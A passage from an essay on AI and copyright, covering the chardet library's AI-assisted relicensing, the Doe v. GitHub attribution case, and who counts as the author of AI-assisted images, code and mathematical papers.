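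The Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, filed a joint brief arguing that licences for AI training are workable. Sag answers that the deals in the news cover a tiny fraction of what developers need, and that licensing will not scale to billions of works. The Justice Department predicts that only the largest technology companies could afford the fees and that established media companies would collect most of the money. Lost licence fees also cannot by themselves establish market harm that makes copying unfair, because a developer owes a fee only if its copying is unfair.

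### How much of the argument survives

Nobody in these cases denies that infringement is the unexcused copying of protected expression. But whether copying is excused depends partly on value. If Stein accepts dilution, whether OpenAI infringed will depend in part on how badly the markets for books and news have suffered. If he follows the Justice Department, lost value will matter only where outputs resemble a work closely enough to replace it. The definition of infringement holds either way, but in the United States it does not separate the complaint about copying from the complaint about lost value.

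The premise that much of the value of code and art is unprotected is stronger. It needs exceptions for comments, names and particular pictures, and perhaps for what a work can teach, if courts come to agree with Brauneis. Copyright still does not protect a program's behaviour, an illustrator's style or an editor's judgement about what matters. Chhabria's theory would let a judge consider competition when deciding whether copying protected material is fair use, but it would not extend copyright to any of these things.

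The licensed image model and the tax adviser trained on pirated novels show that a model can take value without infringing, or infringe without taking value. The dull function also supports this, provided it is long enough to be original. These cases don't address whether copying can cause the loss of value. Chakrabarty's results suggest that it sometimes does, because copying an author's books can make a model good enough to replace her. The copying and the loss are still different wrongs, since a model that learned her style from licensed imitations would cause her the same loss.

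The two claims are therefore only partly separable. Settling the copying claim does not settle the claim about value, because the writers in *Bartz* can collect their $3,000 and still face cheap competition, as could writers who had agreed to license their books. But the question of value may decide the copying claim. A court that finds no harm to a work's market is more likely to excuse the copying, so a novelist may have to prove that she lost sales to win a case about copying, though proof of lost sales alone would not be enough. Bracha and the Justice Department disagree about why training is lawful, but both think copyright should not be stretched to protect her from that kind of loss. The department would leave any such change to elected representatives.

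## Licences and attribution when AI rewrites code

Open-source programmers usually give their code away, so unlike novelists, they can't complain that cheap imitations will cut their sales. In return, some ask that their names stay on the code, and some also ask anyone who improves it to share the improvements. They rely on copyright to enforce these conditions. But copyright protects only expression, so an AI tool that rewrites a program in different text may free its user from them.

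### How copyleft works

A copyleft licence lets anyone use, change and pass on a program, as long as they release modified versions under the same terms. Under the best known, the GPL, anyone who distributes a modified program must license the whole program under the GPL. The LGPL, a milder version for libraries (collections of ready-made functions), lets programs under other terms use the library, but changes to the library itself must stay under the LGPL. Permissive licences have far fewer conditions. The MIT licence allows almost any use, including in closed commercial products, if copies keep the copyright notice and licence text.

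These conditions bind only people who need the copyright holder's permission. Suppose the cylinder function is part of a GPL library with several hundred others. A company that copies the library into a product and sells it needs permission, which the GPL grants only on certain conditions. If the company ignores them, it infringes. But a programmer who looks up the school formulas and writes new functions needs no permission, so the GPL does not apply to her. Nor does it apply to someone who studies the library and takes only its methods.

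A sole author can change a program's licence at will. A project with many contributors has many copyright owners, and tuananh (2026), in *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite*, notes that changing its licence usually requires all of them to consent. If a maintainer replaces all of the other contributors' code with new code that contains none of their expression, the maintainer no longer needs their consent.

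The traditional way to rewrite code without infringing copyright is a clean-room rewrite. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, gives the example of Compaq, which in 1982 cloned the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in software that starts the computer. One team studied IBM's program and wrote a specification of what it did. Another team wrote a new program from the specification. If the two programs looked alike, Compaq could show that its programmers had not copied, and independent creation does not infringe. Such a project used to take teams of engineers weeks or months, and Willison says AI coding agents can do a version of it in hours.

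### Five days to rewrite chardet

The Python library chardet guesses which encoding a text file uses, meaning which letters its numbers stand for. The number 233, for example, is "é" in a common Western European encoding and "й" in a Russian one. Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, as a Python version of Mozilla's detector. He left public life on the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has been responsible for every release since July 2012. Blanchard has made nearly 700 recorded changes to the project, and the next most active contributor has made 48, according to ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*.

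The LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the set of tools that comes with the language. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Blanchard complaining in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could, but that chardet was derived from LGPL code.

On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence and called it a ground-up rewrite. He kept the package name and the public interface (the functions that other programs call). Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written the code. The detailed plan for the rewrite is dated 25 February, five days before the release. According to the changelog in chardet's documentation, the new version is 96.8% accurate on 2,179 test files, 2.3 percentage points more than version 6.0.0.

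Blanchard said he drew up a list of requirements and used a planning tool to turn it into a design document. By his account, he then started in an empty repository (a project folder that records every change) with no access to the old source code, and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. The plan put tests first, followed by the code that had to pass them. Blanchard said he wrote none of the code by hand, but reviewed and tested every part and had Claude revise it.

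He also compared the releases with JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in code. Version 7.0.0 was at most 1.29% similar to the release before it and 0.64% similar to version 1.1. Most pairs of older releases were between 80% and 93% similar.

Two things complicate this account. The plan shows that Claude did look at one file from the old project, a list of character sets and their properties. Claude had also very likely seen all of chardet during training, since the code was public, although Willison notes that outsiders cannot confirm this.

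### Pilgrim's objection

Two days after the release, Pilgrim reappeared and opened a complaint on the project's GitHub page titled "No right to relicense this project". He thanked the maintainers for their work, then said that the LGPL requires modified versions to stay under the LGPL. He thought it irrelevant that they called version 7.0.0 a complete rewrite, because their "ample exposure" to the old code meant they had not worked in a clean room. He added that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

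Blanchard conceded that he had worked on the old code for more than a decade, and that nobody had separated the people who knew it from the people who wrote the new version. But he argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code does not derive from old code, and that he could show this directly by measuring the result.

Blanchard is right that copyright law doesn't require a clean room, which serves mainly as evidence that nobody copied. But his measurement proves less than he suggests. Corbet points out that an AI model could translate chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, and the similarity score would be low although most people would say the translation derived from the original. JPlag also compares the structure of programs and normally ignores names, comments and spacing, so that students can't hide copying by changing them. Under Duan's theory of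 software copyright, the ignored elements are the ones most likely to be protected. A low score is therefore good evidence that Claude did not copy the old program's structure, but weak evidence about whether a few old comments survive.

Anyone could search both versions for surviving comments, and Blanchard's critics had good reason to. Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of both the GPL and the LGPL, said later in March that as far as he knew nobody, including Pilgrim, had found protected expression from earlier versions in 7.0.0 or offered another workable theory of how the release violated the licence. He saw no basis for requiring the release to use the LGPL, though he would probably not have chosen the MIT licence himself.

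Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright. She observes that nobody who rewrites open-source software can fully avoid exposure to public code, and suggests that AI can help by acting as a neutral party between the people who write the specification and those responsible for the new program. Claude doesn't seem entirely neutral, since it had probably trained on the program it was replacing. But even if it had memorized what the old code does, that would not help Pilgrim, because copyright doesn't cover behaviour.

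### What a court would ask, and what contributors might

A court would have to decide whether version 7.0.0 contains protected expression from the older versions. Blanchard's decade of work on the code and Claude's training both show access, which helps prove copying if the two texts are similar but proves little otherwise. The court should look most closely at the file Claude consulted. The properties of character sets are facts, but someone chose which ones to list and how to arrange them, and similar choices made the Westlaw headnotes original as a collection.

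The answer could also depend on the court. Under the test from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a judge could compare the organization of the two programs as well as their text, though Duan would treat most of that organization as functional. The public interface is the only part Blanchard certainly kept. Google copied much of Java's interface, and the Supreme Court held that this was fair use.

None of these facts settles whether Blanchard treated the other contributors fairly. Contributors who gave their work to chardet on the understanding that later versions would stay copyleft would have had the same grievance if JPlag had reported zero similarity. It matters more to them what they understood when they contributed, how much of the library's reputation came from their work, and whether the new version depends on that reputation.

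Blanchard's use of the name therefore matters to the moral question, though it has little to do with copyright. Corbet thinks few people would have objected if Blanchard had published a new library that worked the same way under a name like "detectchar". ShiftMag calls it a mistake to describe the code as independent while shipping it as the next version of the old program. Meeker is more forgiving, because Blanchard may have done as much as anyone to shape what users expected of chardet in 2026. Willison recalls a comment that it would be absurd to bar Blanchard from writing an encoding detector because he had volunteered to maintain one. That is a good defence of writing the new library, but it doesn't explain why he needed the old name.

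Blanchard later changed the licence again, from MIT to 0BSD, which does not require copies to keep a notice. According to Meeker, Blanchard hoped to avoid the question of whether AI-generated code can be copyrighted. So people who use the new chardet do not have to mention Blanchard or Pilgrim. Corbet had predicted that the change of licence would stand unless Pilgrim brought in lawyers, and chardet's changelog still lists version 7.0.0 under 0BSD.

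### Could anyone do this to any program?

The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quotes, expects "huge consequences" now that people can recreate a program from its test suite alone. A test suite lists inputs and the results a program should give, so it works as a specification that a computer can check. Ronacher wonders whether copyleft programs will reappear under permissive licences and closed programs as open-source ones, or the reverse.

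Corbet likewise thinks that all software licensing could be at risk, which he finds somewhat ironic because copyleft's real goal may have been to end copyright. But copyleft projects are more exposed than companies. They publish their source code and usually their tests, whereas anyone recreating a closed program has to work out its behaviour from outside. A copyleft project could keep its tests private, but outside contributors would then have no easy way to check their changes.

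Meeker thinks copyleft is dying anyway, of "a slow, lingering malaise", and doubts that many people will use AI just to escape it. Somebody has to maintain a rewrite as a separate program, which nearly always costs more than complying with the licence, and users may not trust it. Blanchard avoided both problems because he already maintained chardet and kept its name, whereas a stranger's rewrite would have started without its users.

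### Doe v. GitHub

The other dispute, *Doe v. GitHub*, is about credit. Anonymous programmers are suing GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over the coding tool Copilot. Many open-source licences require anyone who copies the code to include the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence text. The programmers say Copilot sometimes outputs their code almost verbatim without any of these.

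They relied on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 statute that forbids intentionally removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms, from a work. The statute allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. As EFF (2025) pointed out when the case was on appeal, the plaintiffs did not claim that the output infringes their copyright.

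Judge Jon Tigar initially accepted part of the claim, according to Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight* (2024). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reports that he later dismissed it because he read section 1202 as applying only to identical copies, and the programmers had not plausibly alleged that Copilot produced any. In September 2024 he let them appeal on that point before the rest of the case ended, according to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

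Both answers to the identicality question have awkward results. If section 1202 covers only identical copies, someone can delete the author's name from a long program, change one variable, and escape liability. If it also covers similar works, anyone who writes code that resembles an existing program, and naturally doesn't credit its author, could face a claim for thousands of dollars. On appeal, the Authors Guild and publishers' associations supported the programmers, while EFF, the Authors Alliance and a group of law professors supported the companies.

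At the hearing on 11 February 2026, the Ninth Circuit's judges asked how to draw the line, according to *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies* (Miller and Robertson, 2026) described the panel as sceptical of the programmers.

The panel ruled for the companies on 16 September. Its opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026) held that the programmers had standing to sue, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but had not stated a claim. Judge Miller asked whether anyone had removed the information, not how closely the output matched the original. He reasoned that, on the programmers' own account, Copilot creates new works that never had the names on them and does not take names off existing copies.

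An exact match therefore seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient. The programmers lost even though they had alleged nearly verbatim output. But *Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry group that backed the companies, acknowledges that similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the information.

It is strange to call a nearly verbatim copy a new work. A clerk who photocopies a page with the author's name taped over has removed the name. Miller's reasoning suggests that a clerk who types the same page from memory and leaves the name off has removed nothing, although a reader gets the same page either way. He answers that copyright already covers this, and he declined to turn ordinary infringement claims into claims under section 1202. That is a fair reading of the word "remove", but it does little for someone whose copied code is too short or too functional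 to support an infringement claim, and Copilot's output is often both.

How the code was made therefore matters more in the Copilot dispute than in the chardet one. Pilgrim objected to Blanchard's process, but copyright in the new chardet depends mainly on the finished text. Section 1202 does depend on the process, although the programmers objected to Copilot's finished text.

The ruling leaves several legal claims available. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes Karen Sandler, who directs the Software Freedom Conservancy, as saying it is "very easy to overread this decision". The programmers also argued on appeal that the companies had removed the information while preparing the training data, but Miller declined to consider this because the complaint was about output. Programmers in another case could include this claim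 in their complaint, but would need evidence of what the companies did to the files. Two breach of contract claims, including one about the open-source licences, also remain before the district court.

The contract claims come closest to the programmers' grievance, because they are about whether the companies followed the terms on which programmers offered the code. But they may face the same obstacle as copyleft. If training is fair use, the companies could answer that they never needed the licences and so never accepted them.

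### Credit and reciprocity

Pilgrim wanted chardet to go back to the LGPL. He did not ask for money or try to stop people from using it. The programmers suing GitHub had published code that anyone could copy, and they complained about missing names and licences. Duane O'Brien, who heads the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that nearly every open-source licence requires copies to keep the copyright notice and attribution, and that companies building AI tools should honour this. Likewise, in the survey by Stalnaker and colleagues, more developers wanted credit than money.

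Credit and reciprocity may therefore matter more to many programmers than control over the text. The lawsuit is weak evidence for this, since lawyers may have chosen section 1202 for its damages. Reciprocity is also a form of control over what others do with later versions. The programmers who care most about reciprocity choose copyleft licences, while Blanchard and many others prefer permissive ones.

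If programmers want credit, some of it would be easy to provide. Blanchard could name Pilgrim and the other contributors in the documentation of every release, whatever the licence. When Copilot outputs a long passage verbatim, a search of its training data could in principle find the source. Credit is harder to assign when a model's answer draws on dozens of similar programs.

Reciprocity is harder to preserve, and it can conflict with what a program's users need. The condition Pilgrim wanted to keep had excluded chardet from Python's standard library. Meeker fears more disputes of this kind as the first generation of open-source programmers retires or dies. Their copyrights will pass to heirs who may not care about open source, or may dislike it, and who could enforce the old terms for seventy years.

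## Who counts as the author of AI-assisted work

The word "author" covers at least three things that usually go together but don't have to. An author may own the copyright, receive credit, such as a name on a title page or in a project's history, or answer for the work, which means correcting it, defending it and taking the blame if it turns out to be wrong or copied. Heirs who inherit a programmer's copyright may own code that they did not write and could not explain. When a ghostwriter writes a celebrity's memoir, the celebrity gets the credit and most of the blame, and who owns the copyright depends on their contract.

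AI makes it common for people to be responsible for work they did not write and may not own. Dan Blanchard is responsible for the new version of chardet, although he wrote none of its code by hand and most of it may have no copyright owner.

### The Creativity Machine

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine and tried to register the copyright in a picture it had produced, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", naming the machine as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The court reasoned that many provisions of the Copyright Act make sense only if authors are people, according to the government's brief in a later case, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). For example, the length of a copyright generally depends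 on when the author dies, and an author's widow or children can exercise some of the rights.

Thaler asked the Supreme Court whether copyright can cover AI output to which no person made a direct, traditional authorial contribution. On 2 March 2026 the Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal is not a ruling on the question, and the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) that the Court could still consider the human authorship requirement in another case.

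The ruling in *Thaler* settled little about AI-assisted work, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no person contributed to the picture. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the appeals court would not consider this argument because he had not made it to the Office. Most people who use an image model want to be the author, so the harder question is how much they have to contribute to qualify.

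### More than 600 prompts

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), the Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not make a user the author of the output. Prompts work as instructions that convey unprotected ideas, and the system determines how to express them.

The Office relied partly on cases about people who hire others to carry out their plans. Someone who delegates the execution can be the author only if that execution is "rote or mechanical transcription". A novelist who dictates to a typist meets that test, but a collector who describes a painting to an artist and rejects several attempts before accepting one does not.

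The Office illustrated the gap between a prompt and its result by asking Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper in foggy weather. The long prompt also specified the lighting, the lens and "highly detailed wood". The picture included the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the wood. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, and the picture showed a human hand holding the newspaper.

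Users can still own their other contributions. Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with rosebuds and leaves by hand, then gave the drawing to an AI system and prompted it for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The drawing's outline and arrangement were clearly visible in the result, so the US Copyright Office registered those parts. It also registered the text of Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and the selection and arrangement of its words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which Midjourney had generated. By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI, according to its brief.

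Jason Allen is challenging this approach in *Allen v. Perlmutter*. His image "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He told the Office that he had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned four images. He eventually asked for variations on one of them, accepted one of the results, retouched it in Photoshop and increased its resolution.

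The Office offered to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the part that Midjourney had generated. He declined and sued in September 2024. He mainly argues that the image reflects his conception, because he chose the scene, tone and composition and refined them hundreds of times. He also argues that accidents have never prevented copyright, citing a 1951 case in which a court remarked that an engraver startled by thunder could adopt the resulting slip of the hand as his own.

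The government replies that the engraver's slip was at least the engraver's own, whereas Allen wants to adopt the expression of a system that fills in whatever the user leaves out. The government cites Midjourney's manual, which warned users that long prompts aren't always better and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. One prompt, for a "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour.

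Nobody can check how closely Allen's image follows his instructions, because he will not disclose his prompts. He compared disclosing them to explaining a magic trick. He did say that his instructions covered things such as genre, tone, colours and composition, which sound much more like ideas than expression. His secrecy weakens his claim to have controlled the details, since the final prompt would be the best evidence of that control.

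His selection among the results also counts for less than the number of attempts suggests. He saw at least 624 × 4 = 2,496 images before he asked for variations. Picking one of 2,496 takes log₂ 2,496, or about 11.3 bits, and picking one of four variations takes 2 more. On the scale that Scheffler and colleagues use to compare works, the total of about 13.3 bits is roughly the information in one English word.

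The answer would change if every choice had shaped the next image, because choosing one of four options 624 times takes 1,248 bits, about as much information as a 106-word passage. The government says nothing in the record shows that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one. This calculation excludes whatever the prompts themselves specified and doesn't measure whether the choices were creative. But it shows why the Office thinks repeating a prompt differs from editing a picture, and why a tool that lets people alter an image step by step could support a much stronger claim. The government concedes that the case does not concern newer models that can edit images on instruction.

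The judgment may be narrower than many artists expect, because it concerns a 2022 product and the judge is reviewing whether the Office acted reasonably on the evidence it had. He will, however, interpret the statute for himself. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says in *Copyrighting AI and Art* that the judgment will probably be the first court decision to directly address how much human direction is enough. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026, and the case was still undecided on 7 July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The law professor Edward Lee has filed a brief supporting Allen on whether people who write prompts are authors, Munck Wilson reports in *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*.

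### Beijing and Prague

The Beijing Internet Court accepted an argument like Allen's in *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023. Li had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion and posted it online, and Liu used it without permission to illustrate a poem. The court held that the picture was Li's work because he had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the technical parameters and adjusted both after seeing early results. It compared the software to a camera and ordered Liu to apologize and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

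Li showed the court his prompts and settings, but Allen has refused to disclose his, so the two cases rest on different evidence. The Beijing court and the Copyright Office may also disagree in principle, because the court gave credit for the same sort of trial and adjustment that the Office calls "re-rolling" the dice.

European law also requires a person's free and creative choices. In an early ruling in 2023, the Municipal Court in Prague refused to protect an image that the claimant had generated with DALL·E by asking for two parties signing a contract in a formal setting in Prague, with only their hands visible. The court treated the request as an idea. The prompt was short, so the case doesn't show how a European court would treat a long series of adjustments like Li's.

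### What a prompt contributes if nobody owns a style

People who defend AI training often say that a model which learns an illustrator's style takes nothing that belongs to her, because copyright doesn't protect styles or ideas. By the same rule, a user who describes that style in a prompt doesn't own it either. A prompt that supplies only a style and an idea should therefore not give the user copyright in the result.

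The publisher who asks for a harbour with the illustrator's four features contributes only elements that copyright does not protect. If that were enough to make the publisher an author, the publisher would own a picture because of elements that the illustrator cannot sue anyone for copying. The Office's report quotes a related point from law professors Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, that letting users become authors by approving an output would "effectively vest adopters with rights in ideas".

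That last claim is overstated if it concerns a single picture. Copyright in one picture of a harbour would not stop anyone else from asking for another, which would probably look quite different. Photographers have copyright in their pictures of a bridge without owning the bridge. The photographer needs to show that something in the picture, such as the angle or the timing, came from them, and the publisher needs to show something similar.

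The best reply to the symmetry argument is that some prompts supply more than style and ideas. Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person who gives enough detail for the output to reflect their "original conception of the work" should be regarded as its author. The line between idea and expression depends on detail, as it did for Steinberg's view of Manhattan, where a combination of unprotected features counted as protected expression. Suppose the illustrator writes two pages describing her market square, with the position of all eleven stalls, the slope of each awning and the direction every faceless figure is walking. If a stranger would infringe her copyright by drawing the square from those pages, it is hard to say that they contain only ideas.

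The reply doesn't defeat the symmetry argument, because it uses the same line on both sides, but it does give courts a question they could investigate. A court could run a prompt twenty times and see what all the pictures share. If the shared features would be enough to make one picture substantially similar to another, the prompt probably supplied expression. The twelve owl pitchers share only an idea, so their prompt didn't supply expression. The two-page prompt about eleven stalls might, if the model follows it.

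This test would not work in every case. A model might produce twenty similar pictures because its training data contains thousands like them, and the user deserves no credit for that. A program might produce the same code every time because the task allows only one sensible method. The test also ignores what a user adds by choosing and editing after the first result.

The Office rejects long prompts as a basis for authorship partly because they give users too little control over the output, and that reason has weakened with time. Its 2025 report says that highly detailed prompts could contain expressive elements but that systems did not reliably carry them out. The report also says the conclusion could change if users gained more control. If a current model puts all eleven stalls where the two-page prompt says, the Office would have to explain why the person who wrote it is still only supplying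 instructions.

Artists cannot easily apply the symmetry argument in only one direction. An illustrator who believes she should own her style has to accept that a description of it would then supply protected expression, though that expression would be hers and not the user's. Under the present rules, if she types the prompt herself, describing her own four features, and gets the harbour, she owns no more of it than the publisher would. She would do better to sketch the harbour first and give the model her drawing, as Kashtanova did.

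Starting from one's own drawing or photograph does not always make an AI-assisted image eligible for copyright registration. The Copyright Office refused to register "Suryast", which an AI painting app made by applying the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's own photograph. It found that the photograph was not clearly visible in the result and that the applicant had too little control over how the app applied the style. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the applicant is now suing too.

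### Who owns a function that a model wrote

Programmers often give a model more than an idea. A programmer might decide how to divide a program into functions, name each one, describe what it should do, and write tests that it has to pass. The model then writes the lines inside. For the function that computes the volume of a tin, the programmer's part might look like this:

```
// How much a tin holds, in cubic centimetres.
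// Radius 4 and height 10 should give about 502.7.
function cylinderVolume(radius, height)
```

The model adds the two lines of arithmetic.

The closest precedent is *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a Ninth Circuit case that the government cites against Allen. An employee of the company that wanted the software told the programmers what tasks it should perform and how it should sort data. The court held that she was not an author, since she had done none of the coding and knew no computer language. By that standard, writing the tests gives a programmer no copyright in the function, because tests specify only behaviour, which copyright doesn't cover. The programmer may own the text of the tests if it is original enough.

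The employee in *S.O.S.* supplied much less than a careful designer would, however. On Duan's theory, copyright depends on who wrote the comments and names. Here the programmer wrote the comments and chose `radius` and `height`. The model chose "lid", so that name belongs to nobody. If the same thing happened across two hundred functions, the programmer would probably have a copyright in the comments, the names and perhaps the order of the functions, but not in the executable lines. This result fits Duan's view that copyright shouldn't protect how those lines work, even when a person writes them.

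Ownership of the design is more contested. On Duan's theory the programmer would own none of it, but a court that followed *Altai* might give a programmer who designed the program more than it gave a person who only asked for a program that measures tins. A programmer who also asks a model for the design, as Blanchard partly did, would own less.

An employee's contribution to AI-assisted work normally belongs to the employer. The model's contribution does not, because, as the Office explains, an AI system cannot sign an employment contract or intend to create a joint work. A company can still keep the model's code secret and forbid customers by contract to copy it. But if the code leaks, the company may have no copyright claim against a stranger who uses the lines the model wrote. Copyleft projects are in a weaker position, because they publish their code and cannot enforce their licences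 without copyright.

### Who signs the code

Many open-source projects have made rules about credit and responsibility without waiting for courts to settle ownership. Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, must add a "Signed-off-by" line with their names to certify, among other things, that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify this. The person who submits the code must review it, check that it complies with the licence and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An "Assisted-by" line records which AI model helped.

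The kernel's rule therefore separates the person who answers for the code from the tool that helped write it. It addresses the complaint about copying only by making the submitter responsible, which is fair but not a good way to detect copying. Someone who submits fifty lines from a model usually cannot tell whether the lines reproduce another programmer's work, particularly if the resemblance is in what the code does.

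In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, made it "expressly forbidden to contribute to Gentoo any content" created with the help of AI language tools. It cited concerns about copyright, quality and ethics, and said it could reconsider if someone made a case for a tool that raised none of them. A model trained entirely on licensed code might meet the copyright concern, but it could still write bad code, and volunteers would still have to review its code.

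NetBSD, another free operating system, requires written approval from its core team for code generated by a language model. It says such code is "presumed to be tainted code", meaning that it might carry somebody else's licence conditions. The rule protects NetBSD from receiving copied code, but a programmer whose work trained the model gets nothing from it.

None of these projects requires contributors to write code by hand on the grounds that doing so is worthwhile in itself. Gentoo's concern about quality comes nearest to the value complaint, but a model that wrote better code than Gentoo's volunteers would satisfy that concern and strengthen the complaint. The kernel's duty to review preserves one part of the craft, the ability to read and judge someone else's code. It might also preserve the conventions of readable code that suzyahyah fears will lose their purpose, if people do the reviewing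 themselves instead of handing it to another model.

### Books, games and prizes

Scientific publishers have mostly decided that a language model cannot be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they cannot be "responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". *Nature* gives a similar reason and asks authors to document their use of such models. These rules treat authorship as accountability. They leave the named authors to answer for any copying by a model, but don't otherwise address it, and they would not stop a scientist from letting a model draft a whole paper. They therefore address neither of the two complaints that artists and programmers make.

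The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark is for readers who care how a book was written. A writer can use it on a book whose text a person wrote, even with minor help such as spelling or grammar checks. Of these rules, it responds most clearly to the value complaint, because it helps people who value human achievement find it and pay for it. It does not address copying, since a person's novel qualifies even if the plot borrows too much from another book, while a book written by a model trained only on licensed novels would not.

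Amazon's self-publishing service requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, images or translations, and counts this material as AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". The Copyright Office would protect those edits if they were creative enough, so Amazon could class a book as AI-generated even though part of it qualifies for copyright as human work. When Amazon introduced the rule in 2023, it did not show the answers to customers, which made the rule nearly useless to anyone who wanted to buy human work.

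Valve, which runs the Steam game store, shows customers what developers disclose about their use of AI. Since January 2024 it has asked developers to describe any AI-generated art, text, sound and code in their games, and to promise that this material does not infringe copyright. The promise responds to the complaint about copying, and the disclosure responds to the complaint about value. In January 2026 Valve clarified that it was interested in content that players consume, and that developers need not report AI tools that only make their work more efficient. A studio that replaces an illustrator with a model therefore has to tell its customers, but a studio that replaces a programmer with one may not have to. This fits the idea that buyers value achievement in pictures more than in code, although it leaves programmers without the label that an illustrator might use to find customers.

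Prizes depend on honesty more directly, because a prize is a judgement of achievement. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two awards, including game of the year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its studio had agreed that it had not used generative AI but had used some AI-generated textures. These were placeholders that the studio had already replaced. The organizers were enforcing a condition of entry, and the quality of the finished game was not in dispute. Dutton's view that forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement supports their decision, though a few temporary textures misrepresent very little of a long game.

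Allen had entered his picture in Colorado under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". He seems to have expected the judges to understand more from that label than they did. They said afterwards that they had not known Midjourney was an AI system, but would have given him the prize anyway. He kept the prize, and so has received public credit for an image whose copyright he may never own.

### Credit in mathematics

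Mathematicians argue about credit even though almost no ownership is at stake. Copyright protects the wording of a paper, which people rarely fight over, but not its theorems. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs mathematical papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

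Anthropic's practice is the most accurate way to credit whoever found the proof, at least where the model worked with little help. It doesn't conflict with *Thaler*, because that case concerned who legally owns a copyright, and anyone may put a machine's name on a title page. But readers still need to know which people are responsible for the paper, because a model has no career to damage and no duty to answer letters, although it might explain its proof and correct an error in it.

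A company can take that responsibility, and US copyright law already treats an employer as the author of what its staff write at work. But readers can't tell from OpenAI's signature who deserves credit, because the model may have found the main idea alone or a mathematician at the company may have spent three months steering it. The Leiden rule fails in a different way when a person asks a model one question and receives a complete proof, because a human byline then credits that person with work they didn't do.

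Physicists, film-makers and programmers already use a better format, a list of who did what. A paper could name the person who posed the problem, the model that found the argument, the people who checked it and the person who will answer questions. When software has checked that each step of a proof follows, that last person has less to guarantee, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

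Such a list would do little about the copying complaint, because it names the model and not the mathematicians whose papers taught it the method. If the proof depends on one identifiable paper, the people who check the proof can cite that paper as usual. The value complaint is harder to answer. If a mathematician wanted to find the proof herself, neither accurate credits nor a rule reserving the byline for humans would give her back that chance.
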